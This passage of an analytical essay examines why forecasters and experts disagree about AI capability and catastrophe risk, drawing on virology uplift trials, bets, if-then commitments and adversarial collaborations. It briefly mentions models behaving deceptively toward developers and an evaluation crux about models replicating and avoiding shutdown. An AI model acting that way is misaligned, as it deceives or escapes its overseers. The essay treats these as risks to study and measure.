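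The ranking of the three groups is much less certain than the table suggests. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest, with a p-value of 0.065, was between virologists' forecasts and everyone else's for the group with models. The researchers call the order of the groups robust. It held in more than 75% of the random samples they drew from their own respondents, but it could have changed in up to a quarter of them.

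A single trial is also not enough to distinguish good judgement from a habit of guessing low. The result was lower than almost anyone expected, so the group with the lowest predictions was bound to look best. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. A tendency to expect little from AI would have helped superforecasters in this trial and hurt them in those comparisons. That tendency does not explain why they also came closest on the internet-only group, but they may have had a better sense of how often beginners fail.

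The virologists forecast the size of AI's effect better than they forecast the overall success rates. Their median forecast rose by a third, from 30% without models to 40% with them, while the superforecasters' median doubled and the whole sample's more than doubled. In the trial, the group with models did slightly worse than the group without. The virologists' medians were therefore closest to the actual effect when it is measured as a multiple, though in percentage points the superforecasters' gap of eight was slightly closer than the virologists' ten.

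Forecasters in the two studies also erred in opposite directions. In the epidemic study, they expected a model to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test. In the trial survey, they overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Anyone who made both mistakes should conclude that a high test score is weaker evidence of practical help than they had assumed.

### How far the trial moved estimates of risk

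Parry and colleagues also asked about the danger itself, defined as a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result.

Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the median individual change was zero because fewer than half lowered their estimate and fewer than half raised it.

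The researchers then described possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with models succeeded and 5% of the others did, a fivefold uplift, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

All these changes are small compared with the initial disagreement. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% (one such outbreak in 20,000 years) or lower. Another quarter put it at 1% (one in 100 years) or higher, which is at least 200 times as high.

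These are ratios, so a logarithmic scale gives the fairest comparison. The share of the gap that a result closes is the logarithm of the shift divided by the logarithm of 200.

| Change in the risk estimate | Factor | Share of the initial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trial result, 0.3% to 0.2% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Hypothetical fivefold uplift, 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | 16% |
| Hypothetical 50% success, 0.3% to 1.3% | 4.3 | 28% |
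| Lower to upper quartile, 0.005% to 1% | 200 | 100% |

Someone at the lower quartile would need to see more than six separate results, each as striking as a fivefold uplift, to move to the upper quartile. So even if a trial found exactly what worried specialists fear, most of the disagreement would remain.

This is probably because the trial addressed only one of the things people disagree about. Respondents lowered their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, so they apparently accepted the trial as evidence about laboratory skill. Outbreak risk also depends on how many people would try to make a virus, whether they could obtain materials unnoticed, and how often laboratories have accidents. Someone whose outbreak forecast is 0.005% may think that almost nobody with the necessary skill wants to cause an epidemic, in which case a trial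 of novices' skill is nearly irrelevant to that forecast.

Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and their views of the danger were not very different from those of the whole sample. Their median risk estimate was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. That is lower than the whole sample's median, but the difference is very small compared with a 200-fold spread.

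Respondents agreed more closely in the second survey, where Parry and colleagues report a substantially narrower middle range for the forecasts about future trials. They suggest that seeing the trial result and each other's predictions brought the forecasts closer together. The result gave people a reason to revise their views, but learning that one's estimate is unusual can also pull it towards the middle without any new evidence about epidemics. Nobody can say which had more effect, because no group saw only the trial result. There was also no group that answered twice without seeing the result, so three months of other news about AI could have changed the forecasts too.

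The same respondents also made some forecasts that a repeat trial could test. They expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat with 2026 models found a success rate of 25%, nearly all of them would have been badly wrong about AI's usefulness, whatever happened to their estimates of epidemic risk.

### Whether 0.3% contradicts 1.5%

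The median expert in the epidemic study had said the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. o3 met that standard by April 2025, and Williams and colleagues published the finding in July. Active Site approached the institute about the trial survey in August. The median in that survey was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts had given before they considered any new capability.

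The two medians come from different people, so they don't show that the same experts named a warning sign and then ignored it. The trial survey had a larger share of superforecasters, although those in the epidemic study had answered much as the experts did. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's result, and nobody had asked them in advance what it would mean.

Chance could also account for part of the gap. Suppose that in both studies the upper quartile of forecasts was 200 times the lower, and that forecasts followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Two random groups of 46 and 77 people from the same population would then have medians at least five times apart about 8% of the time. The real forecasts were less symmetrical, so 8% is only a rough guide. The starting figures were also identical, at 0.3%, so the medians may be steadier than this calculation implies.

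Differences between the questions explain little of the gap. The trial survey counted economic damage as well as deaths, which should have raised the answer slightly. The epidemic study's condition was that a model would match the virologists in early 2026, and a model had already done so before then.

Safeguards are a better explanation. The experts had said that strong safeguards would bring the risk most of the way back down, and by the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models with new protections against biological misuse. But the experts' 0.4% estimate assumed a legal duty on DNA sellers and private weights for all the most capable models, which no AI company could bring about alone.

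Finally, people may have changed their minds about what the test shows. An expert who imagined a model matching a top team in 2031 probably expected it to be very capable in other ways too. When o3 reached that score in 2025 but was visibly unreliable at much else, the same expert could reasonably decide that the score meant less than they had thought. Someone who simply didn't want to raise their estimate would reason the same way.

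The two medians therefore don't show that any particular person contradicted themselves, but they are a good reason not to use the 1.5% as an estimate of the present risk. The researchers could learn much more by reminding the original 68 respondents of their conditional forecasts and asking them for a new estimate with an explanation. They did something close to this with the trial, which is why its small shifts are easier to interpret. Joint studies by people with opposing views go further by having the opponents choose the questions together.

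### Public bets

A bet adds a penalty for being wrong. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had criticised OpenAI's GPT-4 study, made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists the ten tasks the bet covers, such as understanding a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

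Readers can infer more about Brundage's beliefs than Marcus's from the odds. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. Marcus could have thought AI had a 90% chance of succeeding and still had a good bet, so the two warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Each has also promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

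Much still depends on judgement. A panel will decide what counts as a "Pulitzer-caliber" book, and AI can get credit for a task it hasn't done if the judges think it could have done it at modest cost. The terms have also changed. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of converting proofs into a form computers can check, the two men narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries. They made these changes openly and, rightly, long before the deadline.

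Outsiders have already disagreed about which tasks AI can do. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked him correct, but a commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the programming task. One disputed task didn't change the result of that prediction, but it could decide the bet if AI has clearly done seven others by the end of 2027.

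In March 2025, Litt made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, giving him three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI's Astra model produced significant new results on long-standing problems. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said that no model had yet met the terms but he expected one to do so very soon. He had underestimated the pace of progress and had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now considers "definitely not true".

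Litt, unusually, separated the two issues. He conceded that he had lost on the terms he set, then explained why the event meant less than he had expected. Without that concession, the explanation would have sounded like an excuse.

People can misjudge whether their own forecasts came true, even when the terms look clear. Scott Alexander bet in June 2022 that within three years AI would draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly. He claimed victory that September, but an independent evaluation rejected the images, and his *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) dates the definite win to June 2025. Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She decided that she had been wrong, but then found the matter "more ambiguous than I assumed", as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

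### If-then commitments

Companies and governments can state in advance what they will do, just as forecasters state what they believe. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer promises to delay deployment if necessary. Karnofsky (2024) repeated the condition about delay in a paper that December. People who disagree about whether a capability will arrive in two years or twenty can still agree on what should happen when it does.

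Anthropic's safety levels are commitments of this kind, but they still leave a lot of room for interpretation. The company applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the result of the planning trial was within the range it had set as acceptable. A company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to argue that a result just above the limit did not count.

The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that in 2020, people would have agreed to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should now act as though they had committed to pausing in those cases.

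An obvious weakness of the argument is that nobody signed the 2020 version, so its author chose the thresholds already knowing which ones models had crossed. People in 2020 might also have pictured a deceptive model as far more capable overall than the models that later behaved deceptively, just as Litt pictured a mathematician able to write any paper. A threshold usually stands for a set of abilities that people expect to arrive together. When one arrives alone, people may have a sincere reason to revise the threshold, but outsiders have trouble distinguishing it from a convenient one.

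The timing of an objection helps show whether someone has moved the threshold. Before OpenAI released o3, Righetti already held that written biology tests could only rule a danger out, so a person who shared his view then could discount o3's virology score without moving the threshold. A commitment can include such objections from the beginning. For example, a company could promise to apply its safeguards once a model beats expert virologists, and to lift them only if a later trial of several hundred novices finds an uplift below a stated figure. It could also let an outside body decide whether each condition is met, since Alexander's first claim of victory failed only because someone else graded the pictures.

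## Structured collaboration between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work out together how to interpret a result, whereas a conditional forecast records how one person would interpret it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", proposed that researchers with opposing views agree on a test, and on what each outcome would mean, before they run it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the aim as jointly designing "decisive tests". A neutral umpire often enforces the rules, and each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly.

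When opponents agree on a test beforehand, the loser has a harder time finding fault with it afterwards, but even then few people give up their theory. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had tried the method. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned under what conditions each side's idea held, which is useful even if nobody switches sides.

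Opponents may also struggle to find a test worth running. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that when every theory makes a prediction about a test's result, the test may concern something peripheral to all of them. Two attempts to apply this kind of collaboration to AI had a similar problem.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 project

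In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute made the first large attempt to bring the two sides of the AI debate together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with each other, or that the tournament lacked people who could argue the case for AI risk well.

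*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller and more intensive project that the institute ran in April and May 2023, partly to test those criticisms. The project also led to *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group. Because participants in both groups were chosen for disagreeing strongly and arguing clearly, their views do not represent those of experts in general.

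Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

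The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth. The ratio between the two estimates fell from 250 to about 170, a reduction of only 7% on a logarithmic scale.

The debate explained little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

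### How the project scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes on each forecast for 33 of them and an hour on each forecast for four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

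Each question got two scores. Its value of information is how far the answer would move one person's estimate on average, given how likely that person thinks each answer is. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, to which one gives a 1% chance and the other 44%:

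- 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 1%
- 0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 0.7% ≈ 40%

The question has a high value of information for the second person, whose estimate would move by 44 percentage points on average. It also has a high value of discrimination, because it would remove more than 99% of the two people's disagreement, and they would almost agree by 2030 whatever happened.

The first person's estimate would move by less than two points on average, because someone who is nearly certain expects to learn little from any answer. To allow for this, the researchers also expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum possible. The maximum for the value of information is what a person would learn from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen.

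These percentages come from a logarithmic scale, which makes moderate changes look small. Someone at 25% might fall to about 6% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to about 30% if it didn't. That person would move by 7.5 points on average, a fifth as far as the oracle would move them, yet a question about that event scores only about 5% of the maximum on the project's scale. The median concerned participant found their own best question roughly as informative as this one, so the low scores do not mean that these people expected to learn almost nothing by 2030.

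### The strongest cruxes

The table shows four of the questions that mattered most to one group or to the gap between the two groups. The figures are medians, so those in a single row may come from different people. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, concerned | Expected effect on the gap |
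|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% | 5.4% narrower |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% | 2.1% narrower |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% | 0.6% narrower |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% | 10.3% wider |

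The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters. For the concerned group, they were researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected new evidence to be the cause of any change of mind among people they trusted, and were not simply planning to defer to their peers.

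The median person in either group would not have changed their views on catastrophe after learning the answers to several popular questions. These included whether AI would write published review articles and successful apps by itself, and whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

The evaluator question did the most to bring opponents together. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating by themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

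The researchers show the calculation for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If an evaluator reported these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If nobody had reported them by the deadline, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake and Yael's combined forecast gave the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is:

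0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The gap would be about 1 point, or 4.6%, smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, which they convert to 1.2 points.

Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where evaluators find nothing, which would reassure Yael. A positive finding would have increased this pair's disagreement. Other pairs would respond differently, and the question was expected to remove 23% of one pair's disagreement.

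### Problems with the evaluator question

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the condition about avoiding shutdown was ambiguous. It might mean only that a model could rent computers from several cloud companies and keep spare copies running, or it might mean that a model could break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader considered much harder than the other requirements. If an evaluator found the first ability but not the second, both sides could claim that the result supported them.

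The forecasts were not stable, which is a reason to take this objection seriously. Participants answered the question twice, in slightly different wordings, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a positive finding fell from 40% to 25%. The extra time may explain the change better than the wording does.

Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some of the concerned group thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be slightly reassured, because evaluators would have found the problem in time for governments to respond. One sceptic pointed out that a model might meet the conditions "only barely", and that it could have the abilities without using them to harm anyone.

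Forecasts also reversed on a question about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. In hour-long forecasts, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people may have assumed that such disasters would make governments act. Kahneman's method requires opponents to agree on what an outcome would mean, but the concerned participants disagreed about this even among themselves.

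### Why so little changed

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the two groups simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

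That argument mirrors one of the sceptics' own, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Estimates of the risk can differ greatly depending on which outcome is assumed to require several events. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires four events, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it. The risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Suppose a worried researcher thinks survival requires three events, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, so the risk is 27%. These figures are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' medians, and neither person has assumed anything extreme about a single step.

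The disagreement over these starting points is partly about the burden of proof. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

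The project's report describes the concerned group as more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One forum commenter suggested that this might come from their position rather than their temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is wrong too. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions resolved within two years, whereas this question extends to 2100.

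The groups also had different long-run expectations, although both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics expected machines to struggle with physical work and with the last few tasks that need people. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

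Their estimates for the next thousand years were close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when severe harm might happen, which no test in 2030 could settle.

Discussion also gave participants little direct evidence. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, but the concerned group could mainly offer theory and analogies. The two groups had started with different priors, and hearing an argument again is weak evidence about what AI will do.

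A single percentage may also hide part of the disagreement. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably say 1 in 6, counting only the known star, but if asked whether a star could come up, they could reasonably say 4 in 6, counting the possible stars too. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried researcher who counts every plausible one might therefore give very different percentages even if they know the same facts.

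### Checking the tournament's forecasts in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

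| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But faster AI progress in general could explain all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

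Across all the questions that had been resolved, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, especially the experts. They had predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected faster change in every technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

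Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views about existential risk. The check therefore gives sceptics a reason to expect faster AI progress, but it doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust. It also weakens the case for treating superforecasters' doubts as strong evidence against the danger, because those doubts rest partly on expectations of slow progress.

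### The 2025 joint statement

In July 2025, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, spent two days at a CSET workshop with Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. That essay argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The participants looked for a strongly held disagreement about the near future and, to their surprise, could not find one.

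Nicholas Carlini, who had also attended, then drafted a statement with Kapoor, his co-author Arvind Narayanan, and three *AI 2027* authors. Their statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November and lists 11 points of agreement. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. They also supported independent audits and more technical expertise in government.

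They all thought AI might match or beat the best human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark that the leading developers were then reporting. They also agreed that in 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. Neither a perfect benchmark score nor a failure at a simple task would therefore distinguish between their views.

The two sides did not agree on a list of observations that would settle their disagreement. The clearest candidate was "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. In a footnote, they said they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems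 build better AI systems.

Both events would come late. A policymaker who waited for strong AGI before choosing between the two views would have no time left to prepare for it. The authors recognised this problem and promised to develop measures that could distinguish the two futures earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan later co-wrote *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) with 16 others, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team was among them.

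The two sides still disagree substantially, though not about the near term. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. In those terms, the two sides agreed in their joint statement on many facts about the next few years, but they disagree on what would cause progress to speed up or slow down. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that society will adopt advanced AI slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to need long experience in the real world, while *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate once AI automates AI research.

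Some of what the two sides agreed on has already changed. In the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, their group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Such a researcher is not the same as strong AGI, but an AI that could replace a company's research staff would be close to the self-improvement that Kapoor and Narayanan said would count against their view.

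The authors had also all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's Astra has since produced the mathematical results that led Daniel Litt to concede his bet. The statement did not define "science" or "independently", so whether those results count depends on whether mathematics is a science and how much human help is allowed.

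## What the disputes have in common and where they differ

In all eight disputes, both sides accepted most of the published figures and disagreed about what followed from them. The table gives the main reason for each dispute, though most had more than one. The "higher" reading is the one in which AI is more capable or more dangerous.

| Finding | Higher reading | Lower reading | Main source of difference | Did later evidence narrow it? |
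|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and o1 in biology tests | Danger not ruled out | No extra danger shown | Threshold for action | Partly: OpenAI grew more cautious as scores rose |
| o3 outscores virologists | Anyone can now get expert advice | Written answers are not laboratory work | Test validity | Little: higher scores do not answer the objection |
| Novices in a laboratory | Modest benefit, and newer models are better | No effect, because hand skills are the barrier | Choice of analysis; present or trend | Partly: transcripts showed that bad advice also mattered |
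| Mythos Preview's exploits | Security emergency | Marketing for an incremental model | Trust in the source | Yes for writing exploits, no for finding flaws |
| Software flaws and attacks in 2026 | The predicted harm has begun | Attackers still use old weaknesses | Threat model | Partly: AI-assisted attacks are real, but the added harm is unknown |
| Time horizon of up to 27 hours | AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 | A poor guide to real work | Present or trend; test validity | Partly: fast growth survived reanalysis |
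| METR's developer trials | A slowdown that better tools would end | AI is less useful than it seems | Present or trend | Partly: later data favour a speedup but are unreliable |
| Anthropic's progress doubles in pace | AI is speeding up its own development | Other causes, or an artefact of the scale | Trust in the source | Little: Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |

Six sources of disagreement recur:

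- test validity: whether success on the test means success at the real task
- priors: what the reader believed before seeing the result
- threat model: whether the reader is thinking of a novice or an expert, a lone attacker or a state
- present or trend: whether the reader is judging today's models or the ones that will follow
- trust: whether the reader believes the people who published the result
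- threshold for action: how likely a harm must be to justify the cost of preventing it

Both sides question a study's validity when its result goes against them. Sceptics said the virology test was unlike laboratory work, and people who expect a lot from AI said the developers in METR's first study were unlike most programmers. Both objections are reasonable, but both sides have to apply them to results they welcome too. Someone who dismisses the virology scores because the test involved no laboratory work should take little reassurance from RAND's planning exercise, which also involved none.

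The table omits prior beliefs because they rarely explain how people interpret a particular result. They help explain why people who agree about the result still disagree widely about the overall danger, as the forecasters of epidemic risk did.

When experts disagree about the threat model or the trend, both sides can be right. The laboratory trial is evidence about novices, so it can reassure a reader who worries about novices but not one who worries about a trained team with state funding. Likewise, a model can be harmless today and have a dangerous successor next year. The distinction between current and future models matters most for precautions that take months to prepare.

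*Why They Disagree*, the analysis of podcast debates, offers a rough check on this classification. It used several language models to compare optimists' arguments with pessimists' and look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. On existential risk, 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Present facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

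These percentages come from conversations about AI in general, and language models had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers didn't state. Still, the pattern is similar to that in the eight disputes, where people mostly accepted the scores and argued about causes and the future.

### How much analysis alone can change a result

People can also reach different conclusions because they analyse the same data differently. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the records of 2,053 professional footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. The teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final results.

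Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between players' skin tone and red cards, and nine did not. Most of the 29 estimates were close together. The median odds ratio was 1.31, and 24 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. The full range ran from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds. The highest estimate is almost uninformative because its confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

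Bias and incompetence don't readily explain the spread in results. Team leaders' beliefs before they received the data did not correlate significantly with their results. Among the teams with the most statistical expertise, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others. Teams whose methods other analysts rated more highly reported a median of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest.

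The teams adjusted for very different sets of variables, using 21 combinations in all. Three teams adjusted only for the number of games, so they tested whether dark-skinned players get more red cards. Twenty allowed for the player's position, so they tested the slightly different question of whether dark-skinned players get more red cards than light-skinned players in the same position.

The red-card question may have been unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report a broader test of 100 published studies, in which at least five analysts re-examined one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% found the opposite effect. Claims from experiments held up 13 percentage points more often than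 claims from observational data.

The laboratory trial fits this pattern closely, since "no effect" and "modest benefit" are both summaries of the same data. OpenAI's GPT-4 study and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also fit. Significance in the GPT-4 study depended on a statistical correction, and METR's estimate varied with the assumed difficulty of the benchmark problems.

Differences in analysis explain much less of the other disputes. Reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time of METR's time horizon, so most of the dispute over it is about whether the tasks resemble real work. In the virology dispute, both sides accept the scores, and reanalysing them would not show what a novice can do in a laboratory.

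Registering a plan in advance solves only part of this problem. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that their teams could each have registered a different, defensible analysis and still disagreed. Active Site registered its measure, so the researchers couldn't choose a flattering one afterwards, but other measures were also reasonable.

Comparing results brought the football analysts closer to agreement. Team leaders' beliefs about the red cards became much more similar, and 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a link but that its cause was unknown. The sceptics and worried researchers who debated AI catastrophe in 2023 hardly changed their views, perhaps because they had no shared data to examine.

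### Developers' incentives

Critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating danger for publicity and of minimising it to release products. Anthropic faced both accusations within a few weeks in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating of the risk from automated research.

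Both accusations are plausible, because a company benefits from looking powerful to investors and safe to regulators, so pointing to incentives settles little. If a company would announce a danger whether or not it was real, the announcement is weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety. Critics can have interests too. Altman, for example, sells a competing model. A commenter on Marcus's post about Mythos suspected OpenAI of having used the same trick in 2024, when its o1 model was rumoured to be too dangerous to release.

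Gary Marcus saw more danger in OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study than OpenAI did, and less in Mythos Preview than its developer did. A fixed view of how dangerous AI is would not explain both judgments. He gave specific reasons each time, but he also rejected the developer's account both times, which suggests that trust in the developer can affect how someone interprets a result as much as their general opinion about AI does.

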